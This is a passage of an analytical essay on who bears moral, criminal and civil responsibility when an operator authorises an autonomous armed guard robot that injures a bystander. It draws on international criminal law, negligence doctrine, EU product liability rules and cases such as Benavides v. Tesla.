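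The most common reply is that A is to blame for the decision at 02:14, whatever the robot decided at 02:20. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt made a version of this argument about commanders in 2013. People still program an autonomous weapon and decide to use it, so a human can be responsible for an engagement even if none took part in it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) summarises the argument as saying that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for what follows.

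The same applies to moral blame. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park doesn't choose whom it bites, but few people would accept that as an excuse.

However, the reply makes A's blame depend on the risk and not on the injury. If armed attackers were coming over the fence and the robot had an excellent record, A may have been right to enable level four, and then A isn't to blame even though a bystander got hurt. If A enables level four out of laziness on 40 nights and the yard is empty on 39 of them, A is just as careless on those 39 nights as on the other one. The reply also assumes that A knew the risk. If the manufacturer found the 3% error rate in testing and left it out of the manual, most of the blame belongs to the manufacturer.

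### Accepting responsibility in advance

The signed command could include a line in which A accepts responsibility for any force the robot uses under it. Even without a signature, people who start a machine according to its manual ordinarily signal that they accept responsibility for what it does, as Matthias notes. Edwards, a Royal Air Force officer, argues in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems* that commanders and operators who oversee robots "must surely bear some responsibility" for them.

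The advantage of having A sign for responsibility is that the bystander's family would have somebody who must come to the inquiry and explain. But although A can promise to answer questions, signing a form cannot make A blameworthy. If I sign a statement accepting responsibility for tomorrow's weather, I may owe you an apology when it rains, but I haven't done anything wrong. Sparrow similarly objects that an army can guarantee that somebody answers for every death by always naming the commander, but it then risks punishing officers for things they could not control.

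The promise also has to be voluntary. If A would lose the job for refusing to sign, the signature is poor evidence that A accepted anything. A may also be the wrong person to ask for the promise. Edwards expects that where events move too fast for approval, people will oversee the system mostly by setting its parameters. The security manager set the guard robot's parameters in March.

### Sharing the blame

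Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, list the people who might be held responsible for a crime involving an autonomous weapon: the commander, whoever oversaw the weapon, the manufacturer, the engineers, the programmers and the officials who reviewed it. Each could plead that their role was limited and that nobody could have predicted what such a complicated machine would do.

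That defence is weaker than it sounds, because one person's carelessness doesn't by itself reduce another's blame. Suppose an engineer left a warning out of the manual, the manager gave A twelve robots to watch, B approved the command without looking at the cameras, and A never checked whether the night shift was due. All four deserve some blame, but their faults are modest while the injury is terrible, and none of them deserves as much blame as someone who shot the bystander on purpose. Some people would say that this shortfall in blame is the responsibility gap.

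The shortfall in responsibility may not have to be filled. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Even Matthias describes a case where society simply bears the cost, when a technician on Earth, working with a 20-minute signal delay, loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Sparrow accepts that accidents also happen in war, and objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to hold responsible. Much therefore depends on how often that happens, which people can influence by testing the weapon properly and by limiting where and for how long it may fire.

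### The tracing condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give two conditions that a system must meet for somebody to be responsible for it.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the humans behind it. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. A robot that fires at warm moving shapes has the same defect, since its owners care whether someone is attacking, not whether they are warm.

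The tracing condition requires that an outcome lead back to at least one person who designed or used the system and who understood, or was in a position to understand, two things:

- what the system can do and what effects it might have
- that other people may justifiably blame them for those effects, given their own role

The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A very drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choices when they crash. But they chose to drink earlier, knowing they would drive home, and we trace their responsibility back to that choice.

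An audit log can trace an authorisation to A's smart card, but the tracing condition concerns what A understood. It is met if A had done the drills, knew that the robot can't tell a burglar from a colleague, and understood that an injury would be partly A's own doing. Suppose instead that A reasonably believed, because the training course said so, that the robot recognised staff uniforms. A also thought the decision was really B's, while B thought it was really A's. The engineer knew how the detector worked but had no idea that anyone would use it in a yard where people walk at night. The condition would then not be met, because nobody involved understood enough, even though all the signatures were valid and the log identified A.

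Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a pilot shows how the condition might work. Aircraft have systems that swerve automatically to avoid a collision. The pilot should check before the flight whether the equipment will allow the right action in an emergency. A pilot who skips the check and later can't avoid a collision is responsible because of that earlier failure. But pilots have to rely on mechanics and inspectors, and if one of them was at fault, the responsibility traces back to that person. The equivalent for A would be to test the stop button and the camera delay at the start of each shift. If the designer gave A no way to test them, the designer is more responsible than A for a failure at 02:20.

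The condition is fairly easy to satisfy formally, because only one person needs to understand. That person might be an engineer who warned everybody but had no power to stop the sale. It would be better to require that somebody with authority over the robot understands. Article 26 of the EU AI Act places a similar requirement on deployers, at least for high-risk systems.

### The moral crumple zone

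The opposite danger is that people blame A too much. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can absorb blame in a similar way and protect the reputation of the technology, despite having had little control over it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators had to judge it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with clogged filters. Two weeks later, a headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

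Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the automation handed more control to the pilots, one of whom pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The nose eventually rose so steeply that the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning went silent. Whenever a pilot made the right correction, the warning started again. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion.

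Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly. The guard robot could easily come under a similar rule. Under that rule, if the robot displays each target for five seconds and A misses one while watching eleven other robots, the robot has met its specification and only A has failed.

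Operators are not always blamed when a machine causes harm. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they had no way of noticing the fault, and because months of inquiries had already implicated the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

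A few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is, and experiments that measure blame are better evidence on that. Elish is writing about public perceptions, not legal liability, though she expects perceptions to influence official reports. Still, the case studies suggest that naming operators at all carries a risk. The audit log of the shooting contains only A's and B's names, so a journalist who obtained it could easily write a headline blaming them. The firm could reduce this risk with little effort by also recording in the log the names of the manager who wrote the standing rule and whoever set the staffing levels.

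Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that a vague promise of a "human in the loop" can help an organisation avoid accountability. For example, some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a human who does very little could remove those rights. The paper is mainly about systems that produce decisions, and it accepts that a robot with a human controller has a genuine control loop. But a firm could still put someone at the console to authorise a robot's actions to help the firm avoid accountability.

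### Intent and knowledge in international law

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, covers only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. A private guard's mistake in peacetime is none of these. So suppose that the yard belongs to an army base during a war, in a state that has joined the court, and that the bystander is a civilian. There are two versions of the night:

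- **Seen target.** The robot shows A a person on the screen, and A approves the shot.
- **Lost link.** The radio link fails at 02:17. The robot carries on under command 0417 and shoots the same person at 02:20.

Under Article 30, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Judges at the court have read that phrase as requiring something like virtual certainty, which excludes recklessness.

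If A saw the target, A's guilt depends on who A thought it was. If A knew that the person was a civilian and approved the shot, A committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians, whether the weapon was a robot or a rifle. If A honestly took the civilian for an enemy soldier, A lacked the required knowledge and is not guilty, even if a glance at the second camera would have corrected the mistake. The case is harder if A approved nothing but watched the robot count down and did not press the stop button. The Statute has no general rule about failing to act, so a prosecutor would probably treat enabling level four and then letting the robot fire as a single course of conduct.

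In the lost-link case, A meant to enable level four but did not mean to hurt a civilian, and was at most aware that it might happen. That is not enough for Article 30. If A had known that civilian cleaners would cross the yard at 02:20 and that the robot shoots anything that moves, A would have been practically certain at 02:14 that a civilian would be hurt. It would then hardly matter that the robot chose the target or that the link failed. A is protected in the ordinary version because A did not know what would happen, not because contact was lost.

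Statistics make this awkward. Suppose that each activation carries a 2% chance of shooting a civilian, and that one officer approves 200 activations during a war. If the activations are independent, the chance of at least one such shooting is:

```
1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98
```

The officer can be almost sure that a civilian will be shot eventually, even though it is unlikely on any one occasion. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reads the law as requiring intent tied to a specific attack, which would give the officer a defence on all 200 occasions. Closing this loophole would require treating the decision to keep using the weapon as the relevant conduct.

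### Command responsibility

Under Article 28, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the commander failed to control those forces properly, knew or should have known about the crimes, and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or report them for prosecution. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the one in Article 30. The standard is higher for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

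If A deliberately shot a civilian, B might therefore be guilty for having ignored A's earlier threats to do so, or for covering it up the next morning. But B must have had effective control over A. An official who only countersigns commands, and who can't discipline A or take A off duty, may not have had it. (If B approved the command knowing what A intended, B could also be guilty of assisting the crime, without any need for Article 28.)

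In the lost-link case, Article 28 fails for a simpler reason. It makes B responsible for crimes by subordinates, so if A committed no crime, B isn't liable. The Statute as it stands also seems to rule out treating the robot as the subordinate and A as its commander. The court has jurisdiction only over human beings, so a robot can't commit a crime, and the Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. An amendment could change this.

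### Recklessness and negligence

National criminal law goes further, because it often punishes people who took a bad risk without wanting or expecting the harm. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for state criminal law, someone is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't. In both cases the conduct must be a *gross* deviation from what a reasonable person would do, so an ordinary slip isn't a crime. The Code treats a reckless killing as manslaughter and a negligent one as a lesser offence.

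In the case of the lost link, A was arguably reckless if A knew that the link often failed and that the robot kept shooting when it did, but enabled level four anyway in response to some teenagers on the fence. If A had never read the page about link failures, A was more likely negligent. If the manual said that the robot shuts down when it loses contact, A was neither reckless nor negligent, and investigators should talk to the manufacturer.

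B can be criminally negligent even if A committed no crime. B had to take reasonable care when approving the command, and approving it by telephone without seeing the cameras may fall grossly short of that. But the prosecutor must also show that B's carelessness caused the injury. If the cameras showed an empty yard at 02:13, a careful person in B's place would have approved the command too, so B's failure to check them did not cause the injury.

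American military law also punishes soldiers who neglect a duty, even if only through negligence, and that duty could be the one of "appropriate care" in Directive 3000.09. The offence doesn't require an injury, so it could apply to A on the 39 nights when nobody was in the yard. But a prosecutor would first have to establish what "appropriate care" means.

The results are roughly these:

| Rule | Seen target | Lost link |
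|---|---|---|
| Article 30, applied to A | Guilty if A knew it was a civilian, not if A was honestly mistaken | Not guilty, unless A was practically certain that a civilian would be shot |
| Article 28, applied to B | Guilty if A committed a crime that B should have known about and could have prevented | Not guilty, unless A committed a crime |
| Recklessness | A is guilty if A suspected that it was a civilian and approved the shot without good reason | A or B is guilty if they knew of a serious risk and had no good reason to take it |
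| Negligence | A is guilty if the mistake was grossly careless | A or B is guilty if they were grossly careless in enabling or approving level four |

The table assumes a legal system with offences of reckless and negligent injury. Countries differ in which of these offences they have and in how readily they apply them to soldiers in combat.

### Does the lost link escape prosecution?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a commander whose weapon "kills unforeseeably in an unobserved window" is unlikely to face prosecution. Once an enemy has jammed a drone, only the decisions made before launch matter, and at that stage the operators chose a category of target without seeing any particular one. Afterwards it may be impossible to establish what the drone detected. Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise warn that prosecutors may be unable to prove intent, knowledge or even recklessness, and that nobody would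 then be criminally liable for conduct that would otherwise be an international crime.

Schmitt thinks existing law covers the people who program these weapons and the commanders who send them out. Besides the Rome Statute, the relevant treaties include a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in its judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, that "wilfully" includes recklessness. A national court that followed that reading could convict A for the lost link if A had knowingly taken an outrageous risk with civilian lives.

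Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate unforeseeable deaths from foreseeable ones. If nobody could have foreseen the shot, A wasn't even negligent, and it's hard to see why a court should punish A. The army may still owe something to the victim, and as Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes, the attack may still break the law of war if nobody properly verified the target. The remaining dispute is about deaths that were foreseeable but unintended. Here Castellanos-Jankiewicz seems right about the International Criminal Court, but the claim is weaker for national law, where recklessness and sometimes negligence are enough.

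Prosecutors might not bring the case, because they would usually work for the same state as A and may be reluctant. They would also need evidence. An attack drone destroys itself along with most of what it recorded, while the guard robot would survive with its log intact. A lost-link case is therefore easier to prosecute when it involves a guard robot than when it involves the drones Castellanos-Jankiewicz has in mind.

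### How surgeons' duties are limited

If carelessness is the test, courts need to know how much care to expect from someone who supervises a machine. Surgeons have faced this question for some time. De Snaijer explains in *Trusting Robots* that, under Article 12 of the Swiss Criminal Code, people are negligent if they fail to take the care that the circumstances demand and that they are personally capable of.

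A surgeon who steers a robot with joysticks is responsible for any injuries it causes unless it malfunctions, because the robot is an extension of the surgeon's hands. Other robots do part of the work themselves. CARLO, for example, cuts bone with a laser once the surgeon has given it instructions. The surgeon must plan the operation properly, watch the robot throughout and be ready to take over. But the surgeon is not negligent if the robot cuts healthy tissue and a careful surgeon in the same position could not have regained control in time.

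The same limit would help A. If the robot fires half a second after choosing a target, A isn't negligent for failing to stop it. But under Swiss law, taking on a task you can't handle is itself negligent. A surgeon who doesn't understand the robot's warnings should not operate with it, and an operator who doesn't understand what the robot can do in ten minutes should not enable level four. A would then be at fault for the decision at 02:14, not for reacting too slowly at 02:20.

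Swiss law also has a "principle of trust", which lets members of a surgical team rely on one another to be careful unless there are concrete signs that somebody isn't. It now applies only to humans. De Snaijer proposes extending it to robots that a competent authority has certified as safe, because nobody can check every tiny movement a robot makes, and a surgeon who tried would lose the benefit of using the robot. Under this proposal, the surgeon should distrust a robot until it is certified.

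I would be wary of applying this to armed robots, because a bystander bears the risk without the benefit that a patient gets from surgery. The person who authorises force may also have no certificate to rely on, since European machinery law excludes weapons and most armed robots probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules.

Under the existing principle, if B may trust A to have checked the cameras, B can approve the command without looking and still have a defence, which defeats the purpose of requiring two people. De Snaijer notes that colleagues with joint control of an operation must monitor each other. An army or security firm that wants B to be a real check should therefore give A and B joint control in writing and state that B must look at the cameras too.

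### A statute that protects the user

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes much further than limiting the user's duty of care. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who doesn't commit an offence through the way it drives. If the car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the user isn't guilty of careless driving. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The user still has other duties, such as insuring the car, and must take over when the car signals that this is required. The immunity ends once the time allowed for taking over has run out.

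A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, becomes responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can fine it, order it to fix problems or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information it should have given them, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. It must also nominate an individual to be responsible for this information, and that person can also be prosecuted, even though they may never have sat in the car.

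Matthias would presumably approve of the Act, since he argued in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling large technology companies. But the Act leaves another gap, apparently on purpose. If the company told regulators the truth and the car kills someone anyway, there may be no crime, only regulatory penalties. The government has aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027, so courts won't test how well this works for some time.

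A similar law for guard robots could not protect A completely. Somebody who switches on a self-driving car isn't asking it to hurt anyone, whereas A enables level four so that the robot can. The law could sensibly excuse A for the robot's choice of target, but not for enabling level four against teenagers on a fence. The law would also need an equivalent of the test that the car has to pass, or A would get immunity without anyone having shown that the robot was safe. The nominated individual might be the most useful part to copy. For the guard robot, this could be a manager at the manufacturer who signs the stated error rate and risks prison for knowingly understating it.

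## Who pays compensation when authorised force injures someone

The bystander in the yard has hospital bills and lost wages whether or not a court convicts anybody. The usual way to recover that money is a civil claim, which needs less proof than a prosecution. If a private security firm runs the robot, the bystander could sue A for carelessness, the firm as A's employer, the firm for its own mistakes, and the manufacturer for a defective robot. A lawyer would probably bring all four claims and leave the defendants to argue over who was at fault.

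### Claims against A and the firm

To win against A, the bystander must show that A took less care than a reasonable operator would have, and that this caused the injury. The audit log is strong evidence of causation, since level four stays locked without A's signature. It is weaker evidence of carelessness, because it shows that A opened the whole north yard for ten minutes but not whether A looked at the cameras first. If the log's stored pictures show armed men coming over the fence and nobody else in sight, A probably acted reasonably, and the claim may fail.

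In most countries, though, private guards have little more right to shoot people than anyone else has. In *Katko v. Briney*, a 1971 case from Iowa, the owners of an empty farmhouse had rigged a shotgun to fire at whoever opened the bedroom door. It badly injured the leg of a man who had broken in to steal old bottles. A jury awarded him $20,000, plus $10,000 to punish the owners, and the state's supreme court upheld the award on the principle that owners may not use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person. The security manager who wrote the guard robot's standing rule is in much the same position as those owners, who were also absent when the force was used.

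Suing A would not fully compensate the bystander, because A cannot afford the damages. If the injury costs €2 million over the bystander's lifetime and a court orders A to pay €7,000 a year, paying the full amount would take about 286 years.

The claim against A's employer is therefore worth much more. In English-speaking countries, employers must generally pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The bystander must still prove that an employee was careless, but not always which one. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a patient came out of an operation with a useless hand, and the English Court of Appeal held the hospital liable although he could not say who on the staff was at fault. If everybody who could have enabled level four worked for the firm, the bystander may not need to identify A.

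German law is less generous to the injured person, because an employer can usually avoid this kind of claim by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. Firms elsewhere can argue that the employee was acting for themselves and not for the firm. If A had approved the command with a card borrowed from B to settle a grudge, the firm would certainly make that argument.

The bystander can claim for the firm's own mistakes even if A wasn't at fault. The bystander might show that the firm gave A twelve robots to watch, or that nobody told A when the night shift crosses the yard. An operator who had half a second to react wasn't careless, but the firm was probably careless to rely on that operator to protect people. The audit log is less useful here because the evidence is in rosters, training files and the manager's emails. Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, a breach of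 it should also be useful evidence against a firm that uses a high-risk robot, although any fine goes to the authorities rather than the bystander.

If the injured person is a colleague on the night shift, a work-accident scheme may cover the injury. Many countries have such schemes, which pay without proof of fault but bar most claims against the employer. The colleague would get money sooner than by suing, though often less of it, and could usually still sue the manufacturer.

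### The EU's new rules on defective products

A claim over a defective product doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was careless. The Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules on these claims. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. A guard robot sold before then stays under the old rules, even if it shoots someone in 2030. The date seems to apply to each machine and not to the model, so a manufacturer can't stay under the old rules by continuing to sell an old design, as it can with the AI Act's exemption.

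The new directive expressly treats software as a product, which the old one left unclear. The company that wrote the robot's image-recognition software can therefore be liable alongside the company that built the robot. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates it controls or from its failure to supply security updates. A business that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer, so a security firm that mounts a gun on a patrol robot may take on this liability. The directive has no exception for weapons, so it covers the armed robots that machinery law excludes and that the AI Act's high-risk duties mostly don't cover.

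The bystander has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A defect is hard to prove in a robot that is meant to shoot people, because an injury alone does not prove one. The manufacturer would point to the log of command 0417 and argue that the robot fired as A had allowed, at 02:20:31, at level four and in the north yard. If it had fired at 02:26 or in the car park, the log would be the bystander's best evidence of a defect.

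Once the bystander has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, with some protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume certain things unless the manufacturer disproves them:

| What the bystander can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The robot was defective |
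| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot was defective |
| The robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The robot was defective |
| The robot was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

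The presumption about safety rules helps claimants less with armed robots than with lawnmowers, because so few mandatory rules apply to armed robots. The directive's preamble does mention products that lack legally required logging functions, but no EU rule on AI or machinery requires a log to name whoever enabled force, so a manufacturer that omits A's name does not trigger the presumption. The last presumption is probably the most valuable, because a bystander cannot reconstruct why a neural network classified a particular heat signature as an intruder. The bystander would still need an expert to show that a defect was likely.

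The directive also doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes when someone else contributed to the injury. If the robot was defective and A was also careless, the manufacturer owes the bystander the full amount and may then try to recover part of it from A or the firm.

All this depends on national laws that put the directive into effect. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the deadline as 9 December 2026, and in the first days of that month it was not clear how many of the 27 member states would meet it. In a country that is late, the bystander can't rely on the directive directly against a private manufacturer. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The state may also owe the bystander compensation for the delay, but claiming it would take a second lawsuit.

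### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The Product Liability Directive does not help the bystander with claims against A or the security firm for carelessness. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for such claims, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order the providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025. According to Bauer's paper on the economics of liability, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), there is currently no proposal to replace it.

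EU law will help the bystander get test results from the manufacturer, but the audit log that names A may belong to the security firm, and access to it depends on national procedure. The withdrawn law would have closed only part of this gap, because its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems and most armed robots probably aren't high-risk.

Bauer thinks that until late 2027, if anything determines whether the human oversight a business sells is real, it will be contracts. For example, a supplier might promise its customer a large payment if the oversight fails. That could make suppliers more careful, but an injured bystander is not a party to the contract and would not normally receive the payment.

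### A driver, a carmaker and a jury

No court seems to have divided the blame for an armed robot's shot between its operator and its manufacturer. The closest case is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerns a car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

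In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims' side, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the total compensation at about $129 million, which gives:

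```
McGee's share       67% of 129   ≈  $86 million   (not part of the judgment)
Tesla's share       33% of 129   ≈  $43 million
Punitive damages                   $200 million   (Tesla only)

Tesla owes          43 + 200     ≈ $243 million
```

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla (2025) replied, in a motion to overturn the verdict, that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that Florida law judges a design by what was known when the product was made, and that the three features were not standard in 2019.

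Tesla's point about the accelerator seems strong against the braking theory, because a car that brakes while its driver is pressing the accelerator can also be dangerous. The point is weaker against the theory about unsuitable roads. If Autopilot had been unavailable there, McGee might have left the phone on the floor until he stopped, though Tesla calls such claims speculation. A designer could restrict the guard robot in the same way, by making level four unavailable in a yard where people walk at night.

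The car sent Tesla crash data soon after the collision, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the data. In 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes how a hacker then found the data within minutes. The judge decided that Tesla had been negligent but had not hidden the data on purpose. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) therefore made Tesla pay the costs of recovering the data, but did not treat the defect as proven. The new EU directive doesn't expressly require bad faith before a court presumes a defect, so a manufacturer that made the same mistake in Europe might be presumed to have sold a defective product, at least until the data turned up.

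Both sides then used the data. In the reconstructed video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The car was travelling at 62 mph (91 feet a second), so it detected them roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said that the radar had picked up the SUV from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Lawyers would make the same two arguments about a log showing that the guard robot displayed its target for five seconds while A looked at another screen.

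In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the region, the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the Chamber and other business groups filed a brief on Tesla's side, as did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a page that tracks the case, still listed the appeal as pending that summer, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. The main possibilities are:

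| What the appeals court might do | What Tesla would pay |
|---|---|
| Uphold everything | About $243 million |
| Limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, as the three states propose as a fallback | About $170 million |
| Limit them to the same amount as that share | About $85 million |
| Cancel the punitive damages | About $43 million |
| Rule for Tesla on liability | Nothing |

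The court could also order a new trial. Whatever happens, the case shows how much compensation a victim can lose when part of the blame falls on an identifiable person. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own percentage, so Tesla doesn't owe the 67% of the $129 million in compensatory damages that the jury assigned to McGee. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer liable for the same defect would owe the full amount. The punitive damages more than made up the difference in this case, but most victims can't count on those.

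### Police robots and qualified immunity

If the robot belongs to an American city's police force, the bystander can sue A under Section 1983, a federal statute that covers officials who violate constitutional rights. The usual claim is that the officer used unreasonable force, but the constitutional rule on unreasonable force covers only force that an officer applies deliberately. That includes shooting someone A mistook for an intruder. Someone hit by a stray bullet generally has to show that the officer's behaviour "shocks the conscience", which is much harder. It is unclear which rule would apply when the robot picked the target. The bystander could argue that A deliberately allowed the robot to shoot whomever it selected, while A could reply that nobody decided to shoot this person.

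Even if A used unreasonable force, qualified immunity protects A from paying unless the right A violated was "clearly established" at the time. In practice, this often requires an earlier ruling against an officer in a similar situation. Courts have hardly ever ruled on force by robots, so the first people injured by police robots will have the least chance of winning.

In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari argue that police have such protections partly because they face danger and must make split-second decisions, and that this reason applies far less when an officer operates a robot from a distance. They add that police may be justified in shooting at someone who fires at an officer, but hardly at someone who fires at a robot. Judges could easily accept this argument when deciding whether force was reasonable, because that decision takes into account the danger to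 the officer. The argument matters less for immunity, which depends on earlier rulings rather than on that danger. Courts or legislators would have to change the immunity test to give the argument more weight.

The city can't claim qualified immunity, but it doesn't automatically pay for its officers' acts. The bystander must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation. A single decision can count as policy if it comes from an official with the final say on the subject. The authorising official's rank could therefore matter more than who operated the robot. Under San Francisco's short-lived rule, which let only officials in three senior posts authorise deadly force by robot, a victim could have argued that the police chief's approval was city policy. If the rule had let any sergeant approve the force, that argument would probably have failed.

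American police officers who lose civil rights cases rarely pay the compensation themselves. In a 2014 study of dozens of police forces, the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that governments had paid 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in these cases. An officer's inability to pay is therefore much less of an obstacle to compensation than legal immunity is.

Protecting the officer from being sued needn't deprive the victim of compensation. In Germany, when an official carelessly injures somebody while exercising public powers, the state is generally liable in the official's place. The injured bystander would therefore sue the state, which can pay, instead of the officer.

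### Soldiers, the federal government and contractors

American federal law also replaces A with the government as the defendant when A is a soldier or other federal employee who was doing their job. The bystander then has to sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims for the negligence of federal employees. Two of its exceptions, for combat activities in wartime and for injuries in foreign countries, together bar nearly every claim by a civilian on a battlefield.

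For a base inside the United States in peacetime, the most important exception covers "discretionary" acts, meaning choices that involve policy judgement. The army's decision to guard the base with robots is almost certainly discretionary. A's decision at 02:14 is less clear. If an order said "never enable level four while cleaners are on site", A had no discretion to ignore it, and the log and the cleaners' timetable would prove the breach. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate care", which is too vague to remove A's discretion in the same way. Because precise orders help victims claim compensation, cautious government lawyers have a reason to prefer vague ones.

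The robot's manufacturer has a defence of its own. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a marine drowned after a helicopter crash because, his father argued, the escape hatch opened outwards and the water held it shut. The Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment met them
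3. the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't

If the army approved the guard robot's detection software in detail and the manufacturer reported the software's 3% error rate, the manufacturer is probably not liable, but it loses the defence if it withheld that figure. This gives manufacturers a sensible incentive to tell the army the truth, but it leaves the bystander with nobody to sue if the army knew about the risk and bought the robot anyway.

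These rules have already blocked claims over a highly automated weapon system. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Some of the victims' families sued the United States and the companies that made the system. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1992 because the shooting was part of combat.

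### State responsibility and war torts

Families of the *Vincennes* victims eventually received money through a settlement between Iran and the United States. Iran had brought a case at the International Court of Justice, and in the 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and must make full reparation if they break the law of war. Nobody has to identify the person who authorised the force, or show that they meant any harm, as long as the people who used the robot belonged to the state's forces. The claim normally belongs to the victim's government, which may drop it or trade it for something else. Foreign courts usually can't hear a victim's own claim, because states are immune there for their military acts. The state owes nothing under this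 rule if the attack was lawful, as it may be when soldiers take reasonable precautions and still make a mistake.

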